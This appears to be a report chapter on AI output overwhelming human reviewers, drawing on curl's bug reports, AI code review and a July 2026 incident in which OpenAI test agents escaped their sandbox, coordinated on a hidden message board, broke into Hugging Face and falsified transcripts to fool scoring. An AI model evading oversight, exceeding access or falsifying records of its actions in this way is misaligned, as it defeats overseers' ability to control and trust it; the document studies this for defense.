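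Checking a sample of the discarded items offers limited protection. Suppose a security operations center's tool closes 9,900 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, and analysts reopen 40 at random. At 15 minutes each, this takes ten hours, and the sample has about a 0.4% chance of including the attack. Sampling can reveal frequent mistakes, such as closing every alert from one type of device. To find out whether the tool drops rare and serious items, a center has to plant known examples in a test stream and count how many the tool keeps.

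Summaries can also hide disagreement. If two callers say at 2:10 that a bridge is open and a third says at 2:40 that its east lane has collapsed, a tool might write that the bridge is "open with some damage". That loosely fits all three calls, but a dispatcher who relies on it could send a loaded ambulance onto the bridge. The original calls suggest that the bridge was open and then part of it fell. A useful summary would give both accounts with their times and leave an analyst to find out which one is still true.

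Summaries written without AI can also hide conflicting reports. On the day Hurricane Katrina hit, the operations center in Washington received many reports of breaches and one hedged remark, then stated that the levees had apparently held. But an analyst who writes a summary by hand may remember that the reports conflicted and mention it when a colleague asks. Staff who have seen only a machine's summary don't have that memory. A center can reduce the risk by requiring the tool to list conflicting reports separately and state how many of the sources saw the event themselves.

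A shared summary can also spread one error to everyone. Suppose analysts at four agencies read the same incoming reports, and each has a 20% chance of missing a decisive one. If their misses are independent, all four will miss it about once in 600 cases. If they instead rely on one AI summary that omits the decisive report 5% of the time, each agency is better informed on average, but all four miss the report once in 20 cases, about 30 times as often. The real difference would be smaller, because people with similar training and habits tend to miss the same things. If the four analysts always missed the same reports, they would all miss a decisive one 20% of the time, and the shared summary would be safer.

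The four agencies can also make an error in a shared summary look like a confirmed fact. If each repeats the summary in its situation report, an official who reads all four reports will see four organizations in agreement. The 2005 levee reports had this problem on a small scale, because one agency was repeating another's warning. Staff can trace the agreement back to the original witnesses only if the tool records who said what.

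The political scientist Karl Deutsch anticipated part of this problem in his 1971 reply to Simon. As Caulfield summarizes it, Deutsch thought organizations should accept some redundancy so that a single filter couldn't remove relevant information for everyone. A second AI tool can provide redundancy, but two language models trained on similar text may share a weakness. A person who reads some of the original reports is a more independent but slower check.

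The flooding city's three analysts would have just enough time for this. If they check a quarter of the summaries, they have half an hour of working time left, enough for one of them to read 60 original reports, or one in ten. If five people independently report the same collapsing wall, a random one-in-ten sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of their reports, but if only one person reports it, the chance is 10%. A few known people, such as the engineers responsible for a dam, should therefore bypass the filter and phone urgent reports straight to an analyst.

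## Keeping AI output from becoming the flood

The three analysts in the flooding city had a chance of keeping up because their software wrote only 60 summaries an hour. The same software could also write a forecast for every district, a list of options for every forecast and a critique of every option. All of it might be accurate, and the analysts would still fall behind. The argument that AI deepens overload generalizes from cases like this:

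1. Producing another analysis costs almost nothing.
2. Someone has to spend attention on each analysis.
3. The amount of attention available does not grow.
4. AI output therefore outruns human review.

The first premise is roughly true, even for demanding work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that spent an average of $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool in April 2026. The average active developer proposed about 44 changes to the company's programs that month, so the tool cost about $19 per change. A one-page analysis of a flood should take far less computing than one of those changes.

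The second premise is true only of output that reaches someone. An analysis that sits in storage until an official asks for it takes up nobody's time, so a center has more control over whether this premise holds than over whether the others do. The third premise is too strong, because a center can call in more staff. But the conclusion requires only that output grow faster than attention, and calling in staff takes hours, while software can double its output in seconds.

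When AI output arrives faster than people can review it, a queue builds up, people check each item less carefully, or some items go unchecked. All three have happened in software review.

### Wrong reports, then right ones

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project, still leads it, and handles reports of security flaws with a small team. From April 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reported a real flaw. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, according to Stenberg. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were right. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

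Twelve security reports arrived in one week of December 2025, and the team confirmed none of them. "It feels like I've done nothing else this week than handled security reports," Stenberg wrote in his newsletter. He had already tried to discourage such reports by asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day.

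The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports soon dropped substantially. This suggests that the reward had attracted many of the bad reports, but the project also moved to a different reporting site at the same time, which Stenberg thought might explain part of the drop.

From about March, reports came in faster than ever, and this time they were good. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team's confirmation rate had recovered to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

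Accurate reports made the overload worse because each one takes longer to handle than a false one. The team can close a false report once someone shows it is false. After confirming a real flaw, they have to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the program, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the person who reported it. If a false report takes one hour and a real one takes eight, twelve reports take 12 hours when all are false but 26 when two are real. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

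The reports were useful because each real one led to a fix. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find and report one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. Stenberg recalls that the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Almost all the other flaws were minor, but the team had to read the reports to find that out. An operations center would have the same problem if it received a stream of accurate AI analyses and only one in a hundred mattered.

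curl may not be typical. Its bounty attracted more reports than those of comparable projects such as Ruby and Node, whose numbers stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. By April 2026, though, maintainers of dozens of other projects were describing the same rise in AI-assisted reports in a poll that Stenberg ran.

### A company where code outgrew its reviewers

He and colleagues measured the effects of extra output from inside an organization. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. Normally a colleague reviews each proposed change before it is merged into the company's programs. The researchers analyzed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

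Completed changes per developer did roughly double, after ten months. Because more people were also writing code, the total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the work:

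| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but not enough to keep up, and about nine times as many changes went in without any human review. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month.

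None of this showed up in the company's measures of success. The share of proposed changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which shows that the additional work was neither piling up nor being widely rejected. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because it also stays high when reviewers approve changes without looking at them.

Reverts, which undo a merged change, are more informative. If lax review had let through many changes that broke something obvious, reverts should have become more common, but their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. But these rates miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also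 have labeled mainly its safer changes as AI-written. So the revert rate can't establish that the 99 unreviewed changes were as sound as reviewed ones would have been.

An emergency operations center would have even less evidence than a company for judging AI analyses. A company can revert a change in minutes, and the revert leaves a record. An official who evacuates the wrong district because of an unchecked analysis can't undo the evacuation and may never learn which analysis was wrong.

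The company adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on its AI spending, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, but public code also shows signs of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time. The decline included changes with no trace of AI, so the cause may be tired reviewers as much as anything about AI-written code. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

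### Supervising several AI tools

Reviewers at the software company mostly judged finished work, but a reviewer in an operations center may also be directing three or four AI tools while they run, which takes attention before there is anything to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that oversight begins when developers configure an AI agent and plan its task, and continues through checking. A center will therefore underestimate the workload if it counts only the time spent reading output.

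Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI use changes the working day. They spent eight months of 2025 at an American technology company with about 200 employees and published their first findings in February 2026. They observed work two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Counts reports for the university that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Employees also ran several AI agents at once and revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

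These employees created much of the extra load themselves by using the time they saved to start more work. In the argument about easily produced output, the software is the source of the load and people are the bottleneck. The study covers one firm and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. Still, the same pattern is plausible in a crisis, because officials and everyone else in the room will ask for more analyses if they can get each one in thirty seconds.

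A survey of 1,488 American workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, suggests the same. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said it had left them mentally exhausted, with the risk highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 19% more information overload than those who did less, according to Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools*. Respondents also felt more productive with each tool up to three, and less productive beyond that. These results are self-reported, and people who oversee the most AI may feel more overloaded because they have the hardest jobs.

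A better display helps with only part of the problem. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a control screen designed to help developers coordinate and monitor several AI coding sessions at once. Sixteen developers worked on matched tasks with and without it. The researchers concluded that making sessions easier to coordinate and monitor does not by itself make the AI's work easier to verify.

### Military targets in Gaza

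The Israeli military has reportedly used AI to find targets in Gaza, where failing to check an AI output can get people killed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the military had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system later produced 100 in a day. If an officer needs an hour to examine each target, one officer could examine 50 in little more than a week, but 100 a day would require about 13 officers working eight-hour shifts every day.

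In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

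The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts could both be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would do much to resolve the disagreement, but the public has not seen any. Until it does, the case is good evidence that AI can multiply the number of decisions waiting for a person, and weaker evidence about how well people made them. Because a rule that a person must approve every item means little if the person has only 20 seconds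 for each, a center that uses AI to propose actions should record review times and rejection rates from the start.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

The best reply to the argument is that if AI makes writing easier, it should make checking easier too. The company that He and colleagues studied acted on this idea. It raised the share of its changes reviewed by an AI tool from about 19% to 84%, and quality did not drop suddenly. If it had insisted on careful human review of every change, it would have had to hire many more reviewers or accept far fewer changes.

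The case for automated screening is strongest when software can check an item against something other than another opinion. Proposed changes to curl rarely cause the team trouble, unlike reports of flaws, because about 200 automated tests run on each change and nobody has to look at it until it passes. A security report can include a short program that a computer can run to trigger the flaw. In an operations center, software can confirm that a quoted report exists, that the figures in a table add up, or that a road in a proposed route is not on the list of closures. People should not spend time on an analysis that fails such a check.

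An AI reviewer also has to remove items, not just comment on them. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at the software company, and each comment was one more thing a developer might stop to read. Suppose an AI reviewer receives 40 analyses that each take a person three minutes to read, or 120 minutes in total. Discarding 36 of them cuts the reading time to 12 minutes, while adding a one-minute note to all 40 raises it to 160.

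curl's experience with Anthropic's scanner shows where this kind of review stops being enough. The project had signed up for the service, and on 5 November 2026 it received a single email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts. They accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not even bugs, and one was completely wrong: its proposed fix would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

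A second AI tool might well have caught the wrong report. The 36 ordinary bugs are a harder case because they were real mistakes in the code. Whether they mattered was disputed, and the answer depended on how people actually use curl and on the team's recent decision to require more before calling something a vulnerability. The team was also overloaded and had a reason to be strict, so its verdicts are not a neutral measure of the scanner's performance. But someone still had to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of curl's users, which testing the code could not settle.

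In an evacuation, software can check the forecast and road conditions, but an accountable official should choose between the risk to hospital patients who move and the risk to residents who stay. A person should also decide whenever an action is hard to reverse, or when the writing and reviewing tools depend on the same model or source, since the reviewing tool may then repeat the writing tool's mistake.

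Officials can still make many such decisions in advance. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which code changes can be made without human approval, and track which code people no longer review. An operations center could likewise let AI merge duplicate reports or update a map without asking, but require a person's approval to close a hospital. It should write these rules before a crisis, when staff have time to debate them.

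### Limits on AI output

Suppose an AI system sends the flooding city's center 40 unrequested analyses an hour, and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them occupies two of the center's three analysts full time, leaving one to read incoming reports. At 30 seconds per report, that analyst can read 120 an hour, while all three could read 360. With 600 reports arriving each hour, the number left unread doubles from 240 an hour to 480, even if every analysis is correct.

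A center can prevent this with six rules:

1. Cap the number of AI items that people receive per hour.
2. Produce AI output only on request, unless it meets a written exception.
3. Send all of it through one channel.
4. Allow one page for each decision.
5. Put what has changed since the last report first.
6. Name a person on each shift who may switch a source off.

Nobody appears to have tested these rules together in an operations center, though several resemble measures that the curl team adopted under pressure.

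The cap should follow from the time available. If the center can spare 30 analyst-minutes an hour and an item takes three minutes to read, the cap is ten items an hour. Checking time counts too, as in the net-load calculation. If a third of the items need a six-minute check, the average rises to five minutes and the cap falls to six. The software has to rank its output, show analysts only the top items up to the cap, and put the rest in a searchable list. The seventh item may be the important one, so an immediate danger to life should be exempt. Someone should count the exemptions on each shift, because a tool that labels everything urgent would make the cap useless. The alarm system at Milford Haven had a similar fault, ranking 87% of its alarms as high priority.

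AI output is easier to judge when someone has requested it, because that person has a question in mind. But a request can still produce too much at once, as curl's did when it returned 45 findings. Stenberg softened the effect by passing them to his team over several days. A center can't wait that long during a fast crisis, so the request should set a limit, such as the three findings most likely to change the evacuation decision. The written exception covers dangers nobody would think to ask about, like the ammonium nitrate in the Texas fire.

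With a single channel, people don't read the same finding in an email, a chat message and a dashboard, and they can see how many items are open and who is dealing with each. The curl team refuses reports by email, partly because it can't keep track of them there, but more because email makes it harder to publish the full exchange afterwards. When it tried the reporting system on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it found no labels, no count of open reports and no short name for each report that people could use in conversation. A center should look for all three features before choosing a channel, and should keep a telephone line in case the channel fails.

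Length needs its own limit, or the software can stay within the cap by writing longer items. Stenberg finds AI-written reports excessively long however simple the problem is, and he asks for a first paragraph, written by a person, that explains the flaw and its effect in a few sentences. A person who can't write it, he argues, doesn't yet understand the flaw. An operations center could require the same of any analyst who forwards an AI analysis to an official. For a decision about evacuating a riverside district, the top of the page might read:

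"The decision on whether to evacuate is due by 4:00. Since 2:30, the east road has flooded. It happened at 2:50, and two crews saw it. The west road is open. The forecast still has the river overflowing at 6:00."

An official who read the 2:30 version needs only the second sentence. The new page replaces the old one, so pages don't pile up. If nothing has changed, the software should send one line saying so, because officials could otherwise take a software failure to mean that nothing has changed.

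If the other rules fail, the last one is to stop accepting reports for a fixed, announced period. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. It announced the closure and its end date, and kept supporting its paying customers. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had been neglecting. One report reached his private email, and he ignored it. No emergency forced the team to respond, but when the month ended he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. The serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September would have waited up to a month if someone had found it in early July.

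An operations center would switch a source off for an hour or two instead of a month, but it needs the same safeguards. The drillers at Pryor Trust turned off a whole alarm system with no set time for turning it back on. The person in charge of an AI source should set that time at once, tell the other shifts and agencies, and leave the software running so that anyone who needs its output can search it. If the incident log shows that analysts have read 40 items from a source in the past hour and none has changed a decision, that person can switch it off without waiting for a meeting.

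## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set them to attack practice targets in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible, and many agents given one looked for a way to cheat. They left one another messages in a service that supplied them with software. They also reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

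The harm was limited, but staff at both companies had to work out what thousands of AI agents were doing from signals that arrived faster than anyone could read them. An operations center would face the same problem in a larger AI crisis.

### Eight weeks of signs

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August 2026. These are the main signs available to its staff and what people did about them:

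| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw it happen, but OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert showed that something was scanning the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The software service failed under the agents' traffic, and an alert followed the next day | Responders found administrator-level tampering, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
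| 7 July | No new sign | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI mentions no alert, although agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face from 11 July | The tests continued, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
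| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and linked the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI made the link to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. According to a timeline Willison compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI, its responders told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI computer in its own evidence. Each company therefore had part of the answer, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name, so an earlier call might not have revealed the link.

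OpenAI's first contact, on 17 July, was about whether it was a victim. Less than two weeks earlier, its own agents had taken over a service and forced the service to rebuild, so OpenAI also had reason to ask whether it was the source of the attack. Any organization that runs AI agents should ask whether they are responsible when it hears of an attack by an unidentified AI system.

In July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported other early signs in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. People familiar with the matter said that an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. One source also said that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. The reporters could not establish whether either was connected to the attack. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

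### Lost in volume, or seen and not escalated

Staff investigated all three alerts that OpenAI dates, whereas some of the important alerts should have gone unread if too many signals had caused the failure. The clearest case is the alert of 27 June, which doesn't pass the three-question test for overload because staff noticed it two weeks before the attack. They also understood much of it, since they identified both the ExploitGym run and the message board.

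This knowledge apparently did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They approved fixes for the flaws that the responders had found, and testing resumed two days after the alert. A day later, the agents had a new message board. If the leaders had known that the agents had been cooperating, they could have insisted on stopping that before testing resumed. Similarly, during Hurricane Katrina, reports of broken levees reached the desks in Washington but not the officials who could act on them.

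The evidence for overload is indirect. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. These agents were supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about scanning could easily have looked like part of the test. All three alerts came on weekends, when fewer colleagues may have been available to give a second opinion. But OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff received or how many were harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff were overloaded or had alert fatigue.

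During the attack itself, a quieter alert queue would not have helped, because the decisive signals never entered it. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and much of it described the attack plainly. OpenAI had software that checked such reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but OpenAI doesn't report that this alerted anyone.

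The record therefore suggests that signals were seen but not escalated from May through early July, and that signals during the days of the attack were never shown. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI because examining the company's response was outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI has little reason to invent an embarrassing decision, but it may have left out others. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

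OpenAI's monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In Washington in 2005, by contrast, officials waited for bad news to be confirmed. The new rule makes sense because an unnecessary pause in a test usually does much less harm than a break-in.

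OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the judgment after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. If the monitoring wrongly flagged one in 200 of 20,000 agents, it would send 100 false pages. Staff would need 50 hours to handle them at 30 minutes each, and might start to treat pages as routine. OpenAI should publish the number of false pages along with the number of real problems the monitoring catches.

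### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face could see what the attacking agents did on its systems, but not their reasoning. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and several signals considered together revealed the break-in. The company doesn't say how long detection took. The agents first extracted internal data on a Saturday morning, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. It later improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a signal had gone unanswered over the weekend.

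Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's detailed timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its total of about 17,600 recovered actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day. The last column shows how long one person would need to read them at 30 seconds each:

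| Day | Recovered actions | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 31 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 9 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 64 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 32 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 9 |
| Total | 17,613 | 147 |

Five analysts would have needed almost four working days to read every action once. Hugging Face says that AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, and this estimate supports the claim that the work would usually take days. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The timeline also groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters. An analyst who could read a cluster as quickly as a single action would need 52 hours to read them all.

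Reading the log as the attack unfolded would have been much harder than these figures suggest. On 11 July, three people working around the clock could just about have kept up with the attacker's actions, but nobody had yet separated those actions from the records of ordinary users, and doing so was most of the work.

Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading AI models that run on their developers' computers, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), it contained the breach without OpenAI's help. The outside investigators later ran into the same kind of filter, but OpenAI switched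 it off for them. A center can't count on a developer to do this during a crisis, so it should follow Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a model in advance that it can run itself. Running the model itself also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive records inside the organization.

Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for the AI analysis. It had already identified and replaced at least two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found, which is an encouraging outside check. The logs were less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. An outside operations center would usually have only the logs, so it should be cautious about inferring motives.

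### Six days to read 70,000 messages

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could redact confidential material from their report. They write that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

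They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need 583 hours to read everything once. Three people splitting the work would need 194 hours each, which is more than the 144 hours in six days.

Thirty seconds is also optimistic. About 6,000 of the items were files, and the messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense out of context. One agent asked another to find a way to "bind" a "forge" to something, and the investigators never worked out what that meant. They also thought at first that PHASEONE was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name, and that an agent with that name had organized much of the work.

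The transcripts were a far larger task. There were about 1,300, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). If a typical transcript had two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it and 130,000 hours to read them all, about 65 years of full-time work.

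The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 on computing. Ordinary programs first helped to reassemble the message board, because the agents under investigation had split their files into fragments. The raw copy had about 1.2 million entries, which would have taken 10,000 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The analysis agents then searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents to their own detriment. They also matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so the investigators could follow an idea as it spread from one agent to hundreds.

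This analysis showed how quickly the attack spread. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others soon abandoned what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Wijk and colleagues write that it would have been "completely infeasible" to do a similar investigation in the available time without AI, and the reading times support this claim.

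The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than 33 hours, or 11 for each investigator, so the tool easily passes the net-load test if nobody checks its work. But the investigators also had to check the analysis, and they ran out of time. They couldn't read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one for agents evading security checks. Limiting the number and length of the reports might have left time for the analysis from that search.

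The investigators' understanding of the attack also changed a great deal between visits. They started the first visit with about 80 transcripts. By the second they had about 285, which a later check found to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They didn't learn until the third visit, more than a month after the attack, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In a fast crisis, officials would have to decide with evidence closer to what the investigators had on the first visit, so analysts should tell them what share of the records that evidence covers.

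### Records that the agents had altered

The agents wrongly believed that the software scoring the test would read their transcripts to check for cheating, which gave them a reason to falsify them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. In one case, the command on record should have printed REAL, but the output reads SPOOFTEST.

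All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no case where an agent had used the method to hide something important, but a skillful forgery would be harder to find. The investigators' own AI agents were also unreliable at detecting falsifications. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands entirely. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 transcripts but missed a falsification by the agent that had started the message board.

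OpenAI's report appears to disagree, saying that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring software reads. Wijk and colleagues say the tampering changed the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both can be right if the monitoring software reads a different log, but neither report explains whether it does. This matters because even a capable monitor will miss the action if it reads a falsified record.

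The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the underlying computers to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to do so, and they think it unlikely that agents changed anything important. A center can avoid this doubt by copying each record as it is made to a machine that the agents can't reach.

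An independent record also lets people check the AI analysis's conclusions. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the AI agents estimated it from clues such as clock readings. The investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates for actions between those readings were accurate to within a few minutes. Someone in a crisis could do a check like this in an hour if an independent record exists.

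### When the filter shares the fault

GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the transcripts for the investigation, but it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model of comparable scale powered nearly all the others. This created a risk that ordinary alarm systems don't have, because a model that helped carry out an attack might fail to see anything wrong with it, sympathize with the agents, or deliberately mislead investigators. If AI causes a crisis, a center that filters reports with a similar model could miss the reports it most needs.

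The investigators saw some evidence that the AI agents analyzing the intrusion sympathized with the attacking agents. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had labeled it as routine diagnostics. The AI agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. The attacker had received approval from the other attackers on the message board. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the write-up, it cited that approval and suggested that the first agent may have overstated the concern.

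Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they doubt they would have detected a lie. Many of its mistakes had nothing to do with sympathy. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Such errors justify checking the work, whether or not the model has a motive.

A related model can still be a useful monitor, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the falsified commands, although models of the same kind had taken part in the attack. In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran records of the attack past a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent can take them, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the behavior in these records was not designed to fool the reviewer, and a future agent might learn what the reviewer misses.

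A center can partly avoid the problem by treating the model's findings differently from its reports of finding nothing. A person can check the model's report that an agent stole a password by opening the record, but a report that it found no deception points to no record, so trusting it means relying on the model. The investigators followed this principle when they wrote that their searches could not rule out clearer examples of agents deceiving people. Officials should likewise never treat an AI system's report of finding nothing as an all-clear in an AI crisis.

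Another precaution is to use a model from a different developer. Hugging Face happened to do this when it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyze an attack by OpenAI's models before it knew which model was behind the attack. A center may not know either, so it should have models from at least two developers ready and compare their answers. The two may still share a weakness, and other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

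People can also read a random sample themselves. At five minutes for each message and its context, 100 messages take just over eight hours. Such a sample is a good way to check an AI system's estimate of a proportion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the items on the board were about the attack. A hand-read sample of 100 from that period would normally come within 10 percentage points of the true share. But as with discarded security alerts, a sample can easily miss something rare. If none of the 100 messages mentions a certain plan, up to 3% of the 70,000, or about 2,100, could still mention it.

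The sample protects against a faulty filter only if people both choose and read it. To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent trace them, which matched 99 to an agent in the set. For another check, on entries that were not messages, GPT-5.6 Sol also selected the sample. These shortcuts were reasonable given six days for the whole investigation. In a crisis operations center, a random number generator can pick the items and two people can read them while the AI system does everything else.

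Simple counts don't depend on a model's judgment. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. By 20 July, the part of the service that held the board contained some 20 million entries. The investigators' first impression was that ordinary use accounted for less than 5% of the entries that weren't messages. If that is right, a plain count of entries would have been about 20 times its normal level. The service's failure on 4 July was also a crude sign of volume, since the agents' traffic had grown too heavy for it to handle.

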